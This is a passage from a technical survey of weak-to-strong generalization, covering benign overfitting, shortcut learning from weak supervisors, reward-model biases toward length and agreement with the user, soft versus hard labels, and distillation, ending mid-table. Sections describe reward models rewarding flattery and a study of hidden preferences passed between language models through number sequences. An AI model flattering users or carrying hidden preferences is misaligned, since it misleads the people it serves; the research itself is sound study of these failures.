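Larger networks sometimes do better on new inputs even though they memorize more. When Arpit and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits, the networks most accurate on held-out digits were larger than those that did best on clean data. They hypothesize that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. They found no such benefit for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

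Liu and Lu saw the same pattern in their addition task. As networks grew, accuracy on new sums fell around the size at which they could just fit all the training answers, then improved again. A network that can only just fit all the answers has to distort its learned rule to fit the wrong ones, while a larger network has enough capacity to store them separately.

The researchers also found the correct rule inside networks that seemed to have failed. A network can do modular addition, where only the remainder is kept, by using waves of different frequencies, and each hidden unit had one dominant frequency. The researchers kept each unit's dominant frequency and deleted everything else. Even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong, the remaining network solved new sums almost perfectly. The deleted part had contributed little to solving new sums but had stored most of the memorized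 wrong answers. *Reason to Rote* reports something similar in a Qwen2.5 model trained from scratch with 5% of the answers wrong. On the mislabelled training examples, the early layers computed the right answer and later layers replaced it with the memorized one.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* shows how this kind of harmless fit, called benign overfitting, can happen with weak labels. In its model, each input contains signals that indicate the right answer and random noise unique to that input. Some signals are easy and some are hard, and the supervisor can use only the easy ones. It correctly labels most inputs that contain both kinds, and the student learns from these what the hard signals mean. On inputs with only hard signals, half the supervisor's labels are wrong. The student can fit these wrong labels using the noise unique to each input, which won't appear in new inputs. The overfitting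 is benign only if inputs with both kinds of signal are common enough.

### Learning from labels that are close to random

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a two-answer task in which the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, the same as guessing, as the problem grows. The student fits all the supervisor's labels exactly and can represent the supervisor's function perfectly, so it could copy every mistake. They prove that its accuracy on new inputs still approaches 100% under some conditions, but approaches 50% under others.

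Both models are linear. The correct answer depends only on whether one feature is positive or negative. That feature is one of a few that vary more than the rest, and it stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's.

On a new input, the student's score is equivalent to λ times the relevant feature plus random noise, with both the feature and the noise scaled to have variance 1. Its accuracy is

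$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\lambda$$

Accuracy is 51% when λ is 0.03, 75% when λ is 1, and about 97% when λ is 10. The supervisor's λ is very small because it trained on too few examples to pick out the relevant feature. Its labels are still very slightly correlated with that feature, and the student sees many more labels than the supervisor did.

As in Zeinalpour and Najafi's model, training selects the smallest coefficients that fit the weak labels. This favours the relevant feature because a prominent feature varies more and so needs a smaller coefficient to have the same effect on the score. The student fits the rest of the weak labels through a huge number of other features with tiny coefficients, and the contributions of these features mostly cancel out on new inputs.

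To state the condition, let the supervisor train on *n* correct labels and the student on *n*ᵘ weak ones, with *u* above 1. The student has *n*ᵖ features, of which *n*ʳ are prominent, and these account for a fraction *n*^(−*q*) of the total variance. The supervisor has its own values, *q*ᵥᵥ and *r*ᵥᵥ, written with a subscript *w* below. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if

$$u > q_w+r_w-\min\{\,1-r,\;\;p+1-2(q+r)\,\}$$

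and 50% if *u* is below this threshold. The theorem also requires *u* to stay below two upper limits, *q* + *r* and half of *p* + 1 + *q* + *r* − *q*<sub>w</sub> − *r*<sub>w</sub>.

For example, let *n* be 100, with *p* = 3, *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8. The student then has a million features, and about 40 prominent ones have roughly 400 times the variance of the others. Suppose the supervisor has *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.4, with about 630 features, and its six or so prominent ones have 1.6 times the variance of the rest. The threshold for *u* is then 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, or about 158 weak labels. If the student had only 10,000 features, its prominent ones would have about four times the variance of the others. The threshold would rise to 1.7, the highest *u* the theorem covers, so no number of weak labels within the theorem's range would be enough.

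These counts are only illustrative, because the theorem describes the limit of infinite *n*. In Wu and Sahai's simulations with *n* = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels, with no sudden jump.

Adding more weak labels eventually stops helping. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once the labels greatly outnumber the student's features, and Zeinalpour and Najafi proved a similar result for their linear model. Wu and Sahai also expect imitation with fewer labels if the supervisor relies mainly on an irrelevant feature that is moderately prominent to the student, but they haven't proved either prediction for their own model.

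*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more general condition for benign overfitting, which depends on how much of the correct answer the student's main features represent but the supervisor misses. If that part is small, the student can fit every weak label and still do nearly as well as it would have with ground truth. In the essay example, if the supervisor ignored originality and the student represented it prominently, that part would be large and the overfitting would not be benign.

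### What this means for copying on new inputs

The memorization experiments give good reason to expect a larger student to fit its weak labels, including the wrong ones, in fewer passes. They don't show that it will repeat more of the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs. Random labels contain no pattern of errors to learn, so experiments that use only random labels can't show whether larger models are better at learning such a pattern. The verbatim-text experiments have the same limitation, because a model can recite a passage without having learned a rule from it.

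The same detailed features could help a student both memorize individual wrong labels and copy systematic errors. A student that represents a review in enough detail to memorize its label may also detect sarcasm, and the earlier calculation suggests it would learn the rule about sarcasm long before it memorized individual labels. Short training runs would then limit memorization much more than they limit the copying of systematic errors.

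Some fine-tuning results show that wrong examples affect a model's answers to new inputs. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. With 10% incorrect, the model did much worse on test questions than it had before fine-tuning. The drop would probably have been smaller if the model had only memorized the incorrect answers one by one, but part of it could come from the fine-tuning itself. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an older language model, tolerated artificial label noise but did substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the input.

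Neither result compares students of different sizes. To find out whether size increases copying, researchers would need to train several sizes of the same model on errors that follow a known pattern, then measure each one's error-copying rate on inputs outside the training data.

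## Learning the shortcut behind the supervisor's labels

A shortcut is a feature that is easy to detect and often goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second. A weak supervisor might answer "yes" whenever the second sentence takes most of its words from the first. This usually works, as when "a brown dog slept on the sofa" implies "a dog slept". But it fails for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which use the same words to say different things.

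A student can learn this rule instead of the task. Because the supervisor relies on word overlap, its labels follow overlap even on pairs where overlap misleads. The student can detect overlap too, probably more easily than meaning, and can fit almost every label by using it. Correct answers on the misleading pairs contradict the labels and increase the loss, so training moves the student towards overlap. It then makes the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs, like the student that learned the rule about sarcasm.

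### How the share of misleading pairs matters

Suppose the supervisor labels 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are misleading. It follows overlap on 900 of the misleading pairs and labels all the other pairs correctly. A student that uses the correct rule would disagree with 900 of the labels, while one that uses only overlap would disagree with 100.

Let *t* be +1 if the second sentence follows and −1 if it doesn't, and let *o* be +1 for high overlap and −1 for low. The student's score is α*t* + β*o*, and a positive score means "yes". On ordinary pairs, *t* equals *o*, so the score is (α + β)*o* and the label is *o*. On misleading pairs, *t* equals −*o*, so the score is (β − α)*o*, and the average label is (0.9 − 0.1)*o*. With squared loss, the best fit satisfies

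$$\alpha+\beta=1,\qquad \beta-\alpha=0.8$$

which gives α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. The share of misleading pairs doesn't appear in these equations. As long as there are some, the student ends up relying almost entirely on overlap.

The share of misleading pairs does affect how long this takes. Ordinary pairs train only α + β, and misleading pairs train only α − β. A student that starts with the correct rule (α = 1, β = 0) switches to the wrong answer on misleading pairs when β exceeds α. If that takes 10 passes through the data when 30% of the pairs are misleading, it takes about 30 passes when 10% are, and about 300 when 1% are.

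| Misleading pairs | Labels the correct rule contradicts | Labels the overlap rule contradicts | Passes before the student switches | Student's accuracy after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | about 300 | 99% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | about 30 | 90% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 300 | 10 | 70% |

When misleading pairs are rare, a pretrained student may finish training before it switches to the shortcut. But a switch is harder to notice, because the student still scores 99% on data similar to its training data. If half the pairs in deployment are misleading, its accuracy will fall to 50%.

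A student that doesn't start with the correct rule does worse. If both coefficients start at zero and overlap is the stronger feature, the ordinary pairs alone raise β faster than α. The student will then follow overlap on misleading pairs before it has trained on any. Training on misleading pairs with correct labels would reverse this, but the weak supervisor's labels on those pairs mostly reinforce it.

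Most research on shortcuts uses correct labels, so examples where the shortcut fails train the model not to use it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, even with correct labels, relying on a shortcut can lower a linear model's error on new data with the same mix of inputs.

### The supervisor's answer as a shortcut

No shortcut fits weak labels better than the supervisor's own answer. When Burns and colleagues put that answer in every prompt, they phrased it as an opinion: "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". Plain fine-tuning then recovered almost none of the gap, as mentioned earlier. The table adds the average PGR with the confidence loss:

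| Training | Original tasks | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss still helped somewhat on several tasks, but its average benefit mostly disappeared, probably because it strengthens whatever the student already predicts. Once the student bases its predictions on the added sentence, the loss makes it more confident in the supervisor's answers.

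This is an extreme case, because a real supervisor's shortcut isn't written in the prompt and the student has to detect it. But students quickly learned the artificial errors on the longest prompts, so they can learn less obvious shortcuts too. The experiment also shows that knowing the task offers little protection when something else in the input fits the labels perfectly.

### Right answers inside a student that gives wrong ones

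A student that gives the shortcut's answer may still have the information needed for the right one. Burns and colleagues looked for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the features in a model's last layer. Training the probe leaves the model itself unchanged. These are the average accuracies on some of the language tasks:

| Model | How the experimenters got its answers | Accuracy |
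|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | Probe trained on ground truth | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | Probe trained on ground truth | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on ground truth | The model's own output | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels made the right answers easier to read from the model's features, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82% accuracy. The probe on these features was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned students' own output. That output is based on a weighted sum of the last-layer features, so some of the students' errors came from the weights and not from missing information.

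This suggests that copying may occur partly at the model's output, while the correct concept can still be read from inside the model. The evidence is indirect, because the reported accuracies don't separate the inputs the supervisor got wrong from the rest, so the probe may have corrected other kinds of error. The probe also needed ground-truth labels.

Burns and colleagues connect their result to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which examines a known shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained image networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the bird, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. They then measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background. The lowest accuracy was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when they replaced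 the backgrounds with plain grey. When the background had matched the bird in every training image, the lowest accuracy was 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. The networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their output depended too much on the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced only the last layer and trained the new one on a small set with equal numbers of each combination. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, but average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background had helped the model classify the many images where it matched.

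The same method worked on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like those in the example above. The shortcut there is a negation word such as "never", which often appears when the second sentence contradicts the first. Retraining the last layer raised the worst group's accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%.

A new last layer cannot always recover the harder feature. In another test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, and the network had to identify the vehicle. When the digit always predicted the vehicle in training, the network got every image in the worst group wrong, and the researchers couldn't read the vehicle from its features with high accuracy either. They could read the harder feature more accurately when a few training images broke the pattern, or when that feature was simpler than a photograph of a vehicle.

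All the labels in these experiments were correct. A supervisor that judged birds by their backgrounds would label a duck on land as a landbird, and a student trained on such labels might learn worse features than these networks did. The probe experiment used real weak labels, but it didn't isolate a shortcut. Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels to make the right concept easier to read, then looking for it with simple linear methods. Those methods would still need a way to distinguish the right concept from the supervisor's shortcut.

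### Why larger models seemed more likely to use shortcuts

An influential earlier result suggested that larger models rely more on shortcuts. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs. Blond men were rare in the data, so the networks could use gender as a shortcut. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight so that each group counted equally in training. As they widened the network, its average error fell, but its error on the worst group rose from 25.6% to more than 60%.

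The larger networks fitted all the training photographs, including those of blond men, but did badly on new photographs of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large network can use the shortcut for most inputs and memorize the exceptions. Training may favour this solution if it requires less memorization than using the correct feature, which can be noisy. In simulations where the shortcut worked on 90% of the data, the worst group's error rose from 28.5% in the best smaller model to about 55% in very large ones. Larger models did not do worse when the groups were equal in size or the shortcut carried no information.

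This effect depended on the extra weight. Without it, models of every size did badly on the worst group. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger models generally did no worse on the worst group under ordinary training, and that larger pretrained models did better in the bird and sentence-pair datasets. This setup is closer to weak-to-strong training, which normally uses pretrained students and gives no group extra weight.

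Both studies used correct labels, though. In the sentence example, a model trained on correct labels would have to memorize 1,000 exceptions if it used the overlap rule and none if it used the correct rule. With the weak labels, it would have to memorize 100 exceptions to the overlap rule and 900 to the correct rule. If training does favour solutions that need less memorization, weak labels push the model towards the shortcut.

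### Supervisors trained on unbalanced data

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, distinguish two places where a shortcut can enter weak-to-strong training: the data that trained the supervisor, and the data it labels for the student. In both, the minority group is the inputs on which the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land. Let *a* be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, *b* its share of the student's, and *s* its share of the test data.

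Their theory uses linear models. The formulas are simplest when there are many weak labels and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

$$\text{supervisor's error} = k + D(s-a)^2$$

$$\text{student's error} = 1 + D(b-a)^2$$

Here *D* measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's features, and *k*, which is at least 2, grows with the number of features the supervisor uses to represent the groups. The student can't detect those features, so it learns the supervisor's average behaviour on the student's training inputs. The supervisor is most reliable on a mix of the two groups like the one it trained on, so the student inherits more error the further its own mix is from that one.

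For example, let *k* be 3 and *D* be 50, and test both models on equal numbers from each group:

| Minority share, supervisor's data | Minority share, student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 3.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 10% | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 11 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 11 | 9 |

In the second row, the student does worse than its supervisor, and more weak labels wouldn't help. In the last row, balancing the student's data removes most of the gain.

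Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four image datasets, including the bird dataset. They kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only a final classifier. Adding minority examples to the student's data increased the gain when the supervisor had trained on balanced data, but reduced it when the supervisor had trained on unbalanced data. This surprised the researchers, but it fits the sentence example, in which the labels on misleading pairs favour the shortcut. Collecting more varied inputs can therefore reduce the gain if the supervisor labels them.

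Like *What Makes a Strong Model?*, the theory assumes that the supervisor's errors come from limited training data, so it doesn't cover a supervisor that would keep using the shortcut however much data it was trained on.

Their remedy is a second round of training that doesn't require anyone to identify the minority group. After the usual fine-tuning, they keep the inputs on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the weak labels for those inputs. They also replace cross-entropy with a generalized version,

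$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the weak label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss responds less to labels the student finds unlikely. With *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.01, it pushes the student towards the label only a tenth as hard as cross-entropy does.

The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and data mixes. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the worst group rose by about 21% on the bird dataset and by 4% and 8% on two others. All three exceptions occurred when the supervisor had trained on unbalanced data and the student's data was balanced. In that setting, selecting confident examples helped more than changing the loss. The researchers attribute this to the selection removing many minority examples. The student then trains on a mix closer to its supervisor's, with fewer inputs that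 the supervisor is likely to mislabel.

It's unclear how well this would transfer to language models. Burns and colleagues found that the noise-tolerant generalized loss did no better than cross-entropy. They also tried keeping only the examples on which the supervisor was most confident, but this helped only when the weak labels were very inaccurate.

### Shortcuts of human raters

Human raters also use shortcuts, and reward models trained on their choices can learn them in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that raters tend to choose longer answers and answers that agree with the user. Some of the preference for length is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want detail, and detailed answers tend to be longer. Length is a shortcut only when raters or reward models favor it even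 though it adds nothing.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one of an example's two answers was formatted as a list or similar structure, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

A reward model can turn a mild preference into a consistent one. In the standard method, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the model gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)) of being chosen. Suppose raters choose an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, and nothing else distinguishes the answers. The best fit then gives lists a bonus of log(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64 points. When two answers are otherwise equal, the one with a list therefore always scores higher.

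To measure how much the models relied on such features, Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, then asked people to judge a sample of them. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user), the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with most human judges more than half the time. For structure and agreement with the user, they chose the altered answer about as often as people did. So the models seem to have exaggerated some shortcuts and matched the human rate on others.

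The researchers then trained the models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. These are the correctly labelled misleading examples that a weak supervisor can't supply. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But when the unwanted feature was agreeing with the user, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute this rise to overcorrection, since the models had already favoured answers that agreed with the user slightly less than people did.

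Newer reward models still have these problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions that each model judged correctly when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model also favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, penalized wordy answers so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

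To reduce the models' reliance on length, Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's internal features for wordy and concise answers, then removed that direction from the features. In the oldest model, this cut the correlation between length and score on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell by less than a point. The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A shortcut that the model represents separately from the correct concept is easier to remove than one mixed with it.

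None of these comparisons proves that the models got their shortcuts from raters, because a pretrained model may favour agreeable answers before it sees any ratings. Planting a shortcut in the training data gives better evidence. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training answers, 40% in one version. On ordinary examples, the standard reward model was generally the least accurate of those tested, especially when the share was high.

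Replacing the raters with a model doesn't necessarily help. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between answers, guided by a written constitution that discourages flattery and excessive agreement. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave such behaviour a positive weight. This reward model adds up weighted scores for named qualities, so a developer can see that weight and require it to be negative. Qualities missing from the list are harder for such a model to learn from the labels, much as the student that read typed copies couldn't learn the supervisor's error about handwriting.

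## Soft and hard labels

A supervisor can label an example for the student in two formats. A soft label gives the supervisor's probability for each answer, such as 0.55 for "yes" and 0.45 for "no". A hard label keeps only the top answer, so here it gives "yes" a probability of 1. Both formats contain the same mistakes, but they differ in how strongly each mistake affects the student and in how much each example reveals about the supervisor.

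On a yes-or-no question, the student computes a score *z*, called a logit, and converts it into a probability *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). If *q* is the probability in the label, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z} = p - q$$

Gradient descent lowers the score when this difference is positive and raises it when it is negative, so the difference measures how hard the label pulls on the student. Suppose the student gives the true answer a probability of 0.90:

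| Supervisor's probability for the true answer | Supervisor's top answer | Pull of the soft label | Pull of the hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Wrong | 0.85 down | 0.90 down |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 0.45 down | 0.90 down |
| 0.55 | Right | 0.35 down | 0.10 up |
| 0.95 | Right | 0.05 up | 0.10 up |

Compared with a hard label, a soft label halves the pull toward the wrong answer when the supervisor makes a mistake with low confidence, but hardly changes it when the supervisor's confidence is high. But when the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.55, the soft label lowers the student's confidence in that answer, while the hard label raises it.

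### When the supervisor's confidence helps

Let *c* be the supervisor's probability for its top answer, and let *h* be the hard label, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Then

$$q-\tfrac12=(2c-1)\left(h-\tfrac12\right)$$

so a soft label is a hard label moved towards one half. If the student can't tell a group of questions apart, its best fit is the average of their labels. With hard labels, every question has one vote. With soft labels, a vote counts in proportion to 2*c* − 1, so an answer given with 95% confidence counts nine times as much as one given with 55%.

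This weighting can help or harm. Take 100 questions that the student can't tell apart and whose true answer is always "yes":

| Supervisor's answers | Average hard label | Average soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 40 right with 95% confidence, 60 wrong with 55% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 60 right with 55% confidence, 40 wrong with 95% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the student learns the right answer only from soft labels, while in the second it does so only from hard labels. Soft labels therefore help only to the extent that the supervisor is less confident on the examples it gets wrong.

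A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right (*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, 2026). Suppose a well-calibrated supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions that the student can't tell apart. The student learns to give "yes" a probability of 0.7 from the soft labels, as it would from ground truth, but it learns a probability of 1 from the hard labels because they are all "yes".

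Calibration is an average over many questions. Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence, and gets all 100 chemistry questions wrong and the rest right. It is perfectly calibrated, yet its soft labels give the true answer in chemistry a probability of only 0.10. A student that recognizes chemistry questions learns these mistakes from either soft or hard labels. Soft labels can't weaken a systematic error when the supervisor is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

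Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, but training on just the most confident labels helped only when the labels were very inaccurate.

Temperature scaling, the usual way to correct a model's calibration, divides all its logits by one number, the temperature. The experimenter chooses this number using examples with known answers. A temperature of 2 raises a probability of 0.05 to about 0.19, which reduces the pull in the first table from 0.85 to 0.71. It also lowers 0.95 to 0.81, and on a two-answer task it never changes which of two answers the supervisor is more confident in, so it can't single out the mistakes. Yamamoto and Wainwright point out that with either temperature scaling or confidence filtering, the student's objective is still to imitate the supervisor.

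Another approach is to estimate separately which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses examples with known answers to train a network that predicts, from the supervisor's internal features, whether the supervisor's label is right. The student then trains only on the labels the network rates most likely to be right. This could catch mistakes that the supervisor makes confidently, provided the examples with known answers include such mistakes.

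The auxiliary confidence loss reduces the pull of confident mistakes by using the student's own answer. It replaces the soft label *q* with the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,\hat p$$

where *p̂* is the student's own answer turned into a hard label. Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With α at 0.75, a student that gives the true answer 0.90 and a supervisor that gives it 0.05, the target is about 0.76, so the pull falls from 0.85 to 0.14. The student's own mistakes get the same protection. If the student gives the true answer 0.10 and the supervisor gives it 0.95, the upward pull also falls from 0.85 to 0.14.

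Students can inherit miscalibration as well as wrong answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how far the two models' calibration errors can differ. On a two-answer task, this error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy at that confidence, and the limit is

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

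where *d* is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's. If *d* is 0.01, the errors can still differ by 0.10, but if it is 0.0001, they can differ by only 0.01. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor must therefore be badly calibrated too. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. As the supervisor's size increased, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose.

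### What a soft label reveals about the supervisor

Suppose a supervisor accepts any essay longer than 430 words, although the correct minimum is 500. Its log-odds of "accept" are (length − 430) / 100, so it gives "accept" a probability of 0.214 for a 300-word essay and 0.846 for a 600-word essay.

If the student knows that the log-odds change linearly with length, these two soft labels are enough to find the supervisor's minimum. Their log-odds are −1.3 and 1.7, and the line through them crosses zero at exactly 430 words. The student now makes the supervisor's mistake on every essay between 430 and 500 words, although it has seen no essays in that range. From the two hard labels, "reject" and "accept", it could learn only that the supervisor's minimum is somewhere between 300 and 600 words. Even with 100 hard labels for random lengths up to 1,000 words, the nearest labels on either side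 of 430 would be about 20 words apart on average.

With more features, each soft label gives one equation for the supervisor's coefficients, as in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, while each hard label shows only which side of a boundary the input is on. Soft labels therefore let a student with enough data reproduce the supervisor's whole function more closely, including its mistakes, even though they weaken individual mistakes that the supervisor is unsure about. Wu and Sahai used hard labels to prove their results about students that learn from nearly random labels, and they note that one could use the supervisor's scores instead.

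Soft labels can carry information about examples the student never sees. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained networks to fit a fixed set of inputs and labels perfectly, then trained students on the networks' soft labels for only part of the set. The students learned something about the memorized labels of the remaining examples.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compares soft and hard labels as ways of passing a hidden preference from one language model to another through number sequences. In the hard-label version, students trained on numbers written by a biased model. In the soft-label version, the students wrote the numbers and learned from the biased model's probabilities for each token. Students picked up the preference more consistently with soft labels, and with less training. Leaving animal words out of the soft-label loss reduced the effect,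 so part of the preference passed through probabilities for words that weren't in the number sequences. The two versions also differ in which model writes the training text, so the label format may not explain the whole difference.

### How closely students match soft labels

Even when labels reveal the teacher's function, the student may not learn it. Much of the evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which one network, usually a smaller one, learns from another network's soft labels. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how closely students match their teachers when both have the same architecture, so that a perfect match is possible.

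The teacher had trained on only 200 handwritten digits and was about 85% accurate. A student trained on enough images labelled by the teacher agreed with it on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate than the teacher.

The result was different for a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. With few training images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As the researchers added synthetic images with soft labels from the teacher, the student agreed with the teacher on more of the test images, though always on fewer than 80%, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

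Stanton and colleagues traced the imperfect match mainly to optimization. In one test, a student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. When they started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, it reached nearly 100% agreement if the teacher's share was at least 37.5%, but got stuck at a worse solution if it was 25% or less. A perfect match existed, but ordinary training didn't find it. Burns and colleagues mention this difficulty when they discuss why their larger students copied fewer mistakes.

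Agreement with the teacher also overstated how much the students had copied. Students trained by a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Softer labels made students agree more with their teachers. Stanton and colleagues used a group of five networks as the teacher and softened the labels by dividing the logits of both teacher and student by 4 before comparing their probabilities. The student then agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test images, close to the 86% reached with the best combination of settings they tried. Softening the labels improved agreement more than most of the changes they made to the training images.

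Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students usually exaggerated their teacher's confidence across more than 20 image and language settings. On the image tasks, when the teacher was unsure of its answer, the student tended to give that answer an even lower probability. On most of the language tasks, when the teacher was confident, the student was often more confident still. If the same happens with weak labels, a student trained on text could be more confident in its supervisor's confident mistakes than the supervisor is.

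Nagarajan and colleagues' explanation is that gradient descent learns some patterns faster than others, and distillation compounds the difference. Suppose a teacher has learned 99% of one pattern and 40% of another when its training stops. A student that trains for equally long on the teacher's outputs learns the same fractions of what the teacher learned, so it ends up with about 98% of the first pattern and 16% of the second. They proved this for linear models in which the teacher and student use the same data and features. A strong student has different features from its supervisor, so the patterns it is slow to learn may differ from its supervisor's.

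Later papers differ on whether students benefit from matching their teachers more closely. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, students with the same architecture as their teachers gained more from distillation when the two agreed more, though the match was never perfect. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no significant correlation between how closely language models agreed with their teachers and how well they performed.

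### Experiments that compare the formats

In their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and reward modelling, and hard labels for chess and for the linear classifiers on science questions. In chess, the label was the single move to which the supervisor gave the highest probability. The tasks also differed in the number of answers, the amount of data and the length of training, so the lower PGR in chess isn't evidence against hard labels.

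*DA-Cal* (2026) directly compares hard and soft labels in image segmentation, where a model assigns every pixel to a category such as road or car. Replacing hard labels with uncalibrated soft ones lowered the model's score for overlap between predicted and true regions by 7.0%, even though the model's own calibration improved. According to the paper, perfectly calibrated soft labels would give the same training signal on average as hard labels drawn at random from the true probabilities.

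Other results from computer vision are mixed. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) reports that hard labels are the most common choice when a model labels training data for itself or another model, though some studies did better with soft ones. It adds that soft labels produce weaker gradients, which can make large networks harder to train.

These image experiments don't measure how often a pretrained language model copies its supervisor's errors. Measuring this would require training two students from the same model on the same inputs, one with the supervisor's probabilities and the other with its top answers. The result would probably depend on the amount of data, because training on probabilities pushes the student less strongly toward mistakes the supervisor is unsure about, starting with the first example, while the student needs many examples to reproduce the supervisor's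 function.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The loss also affects how the student uses a soft label. Training on soft labels with cross-entropy minimizes the forward KL divergence, *D*(supervisor ‖ student). The reverse KL divergence is *D*(student ‖ supervisor). An exact copy of the supervisor is still the best fit under both, but the losses pull differently along the way. On a two-answer task, the slope of the reverse KL divergence is

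$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as the student becomes more certain. If the student assigns the true answer a probability of 0.99 and the supervisor assigns it 0.05, the downward pull is 0.94 with forward KL and only 0.07 with reverse KL. Like the confidence loss, reverse KL therefore protects the student's confident answers, right or wrong.

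Reverse cross-entropy also swaps the two models, but it behaves differently from reverse KL. Its slope is

$$-p(1-p)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This always pushes the student towards the supervisor's top answer, and harder when the supervisor is more confident. Trained to the end, the student would give that answer a probability of 1, as it would with a hard label. The table shows the pulls on the student from the first example, which gives the true answer 0.90:

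| Supervisor's probability for the true answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
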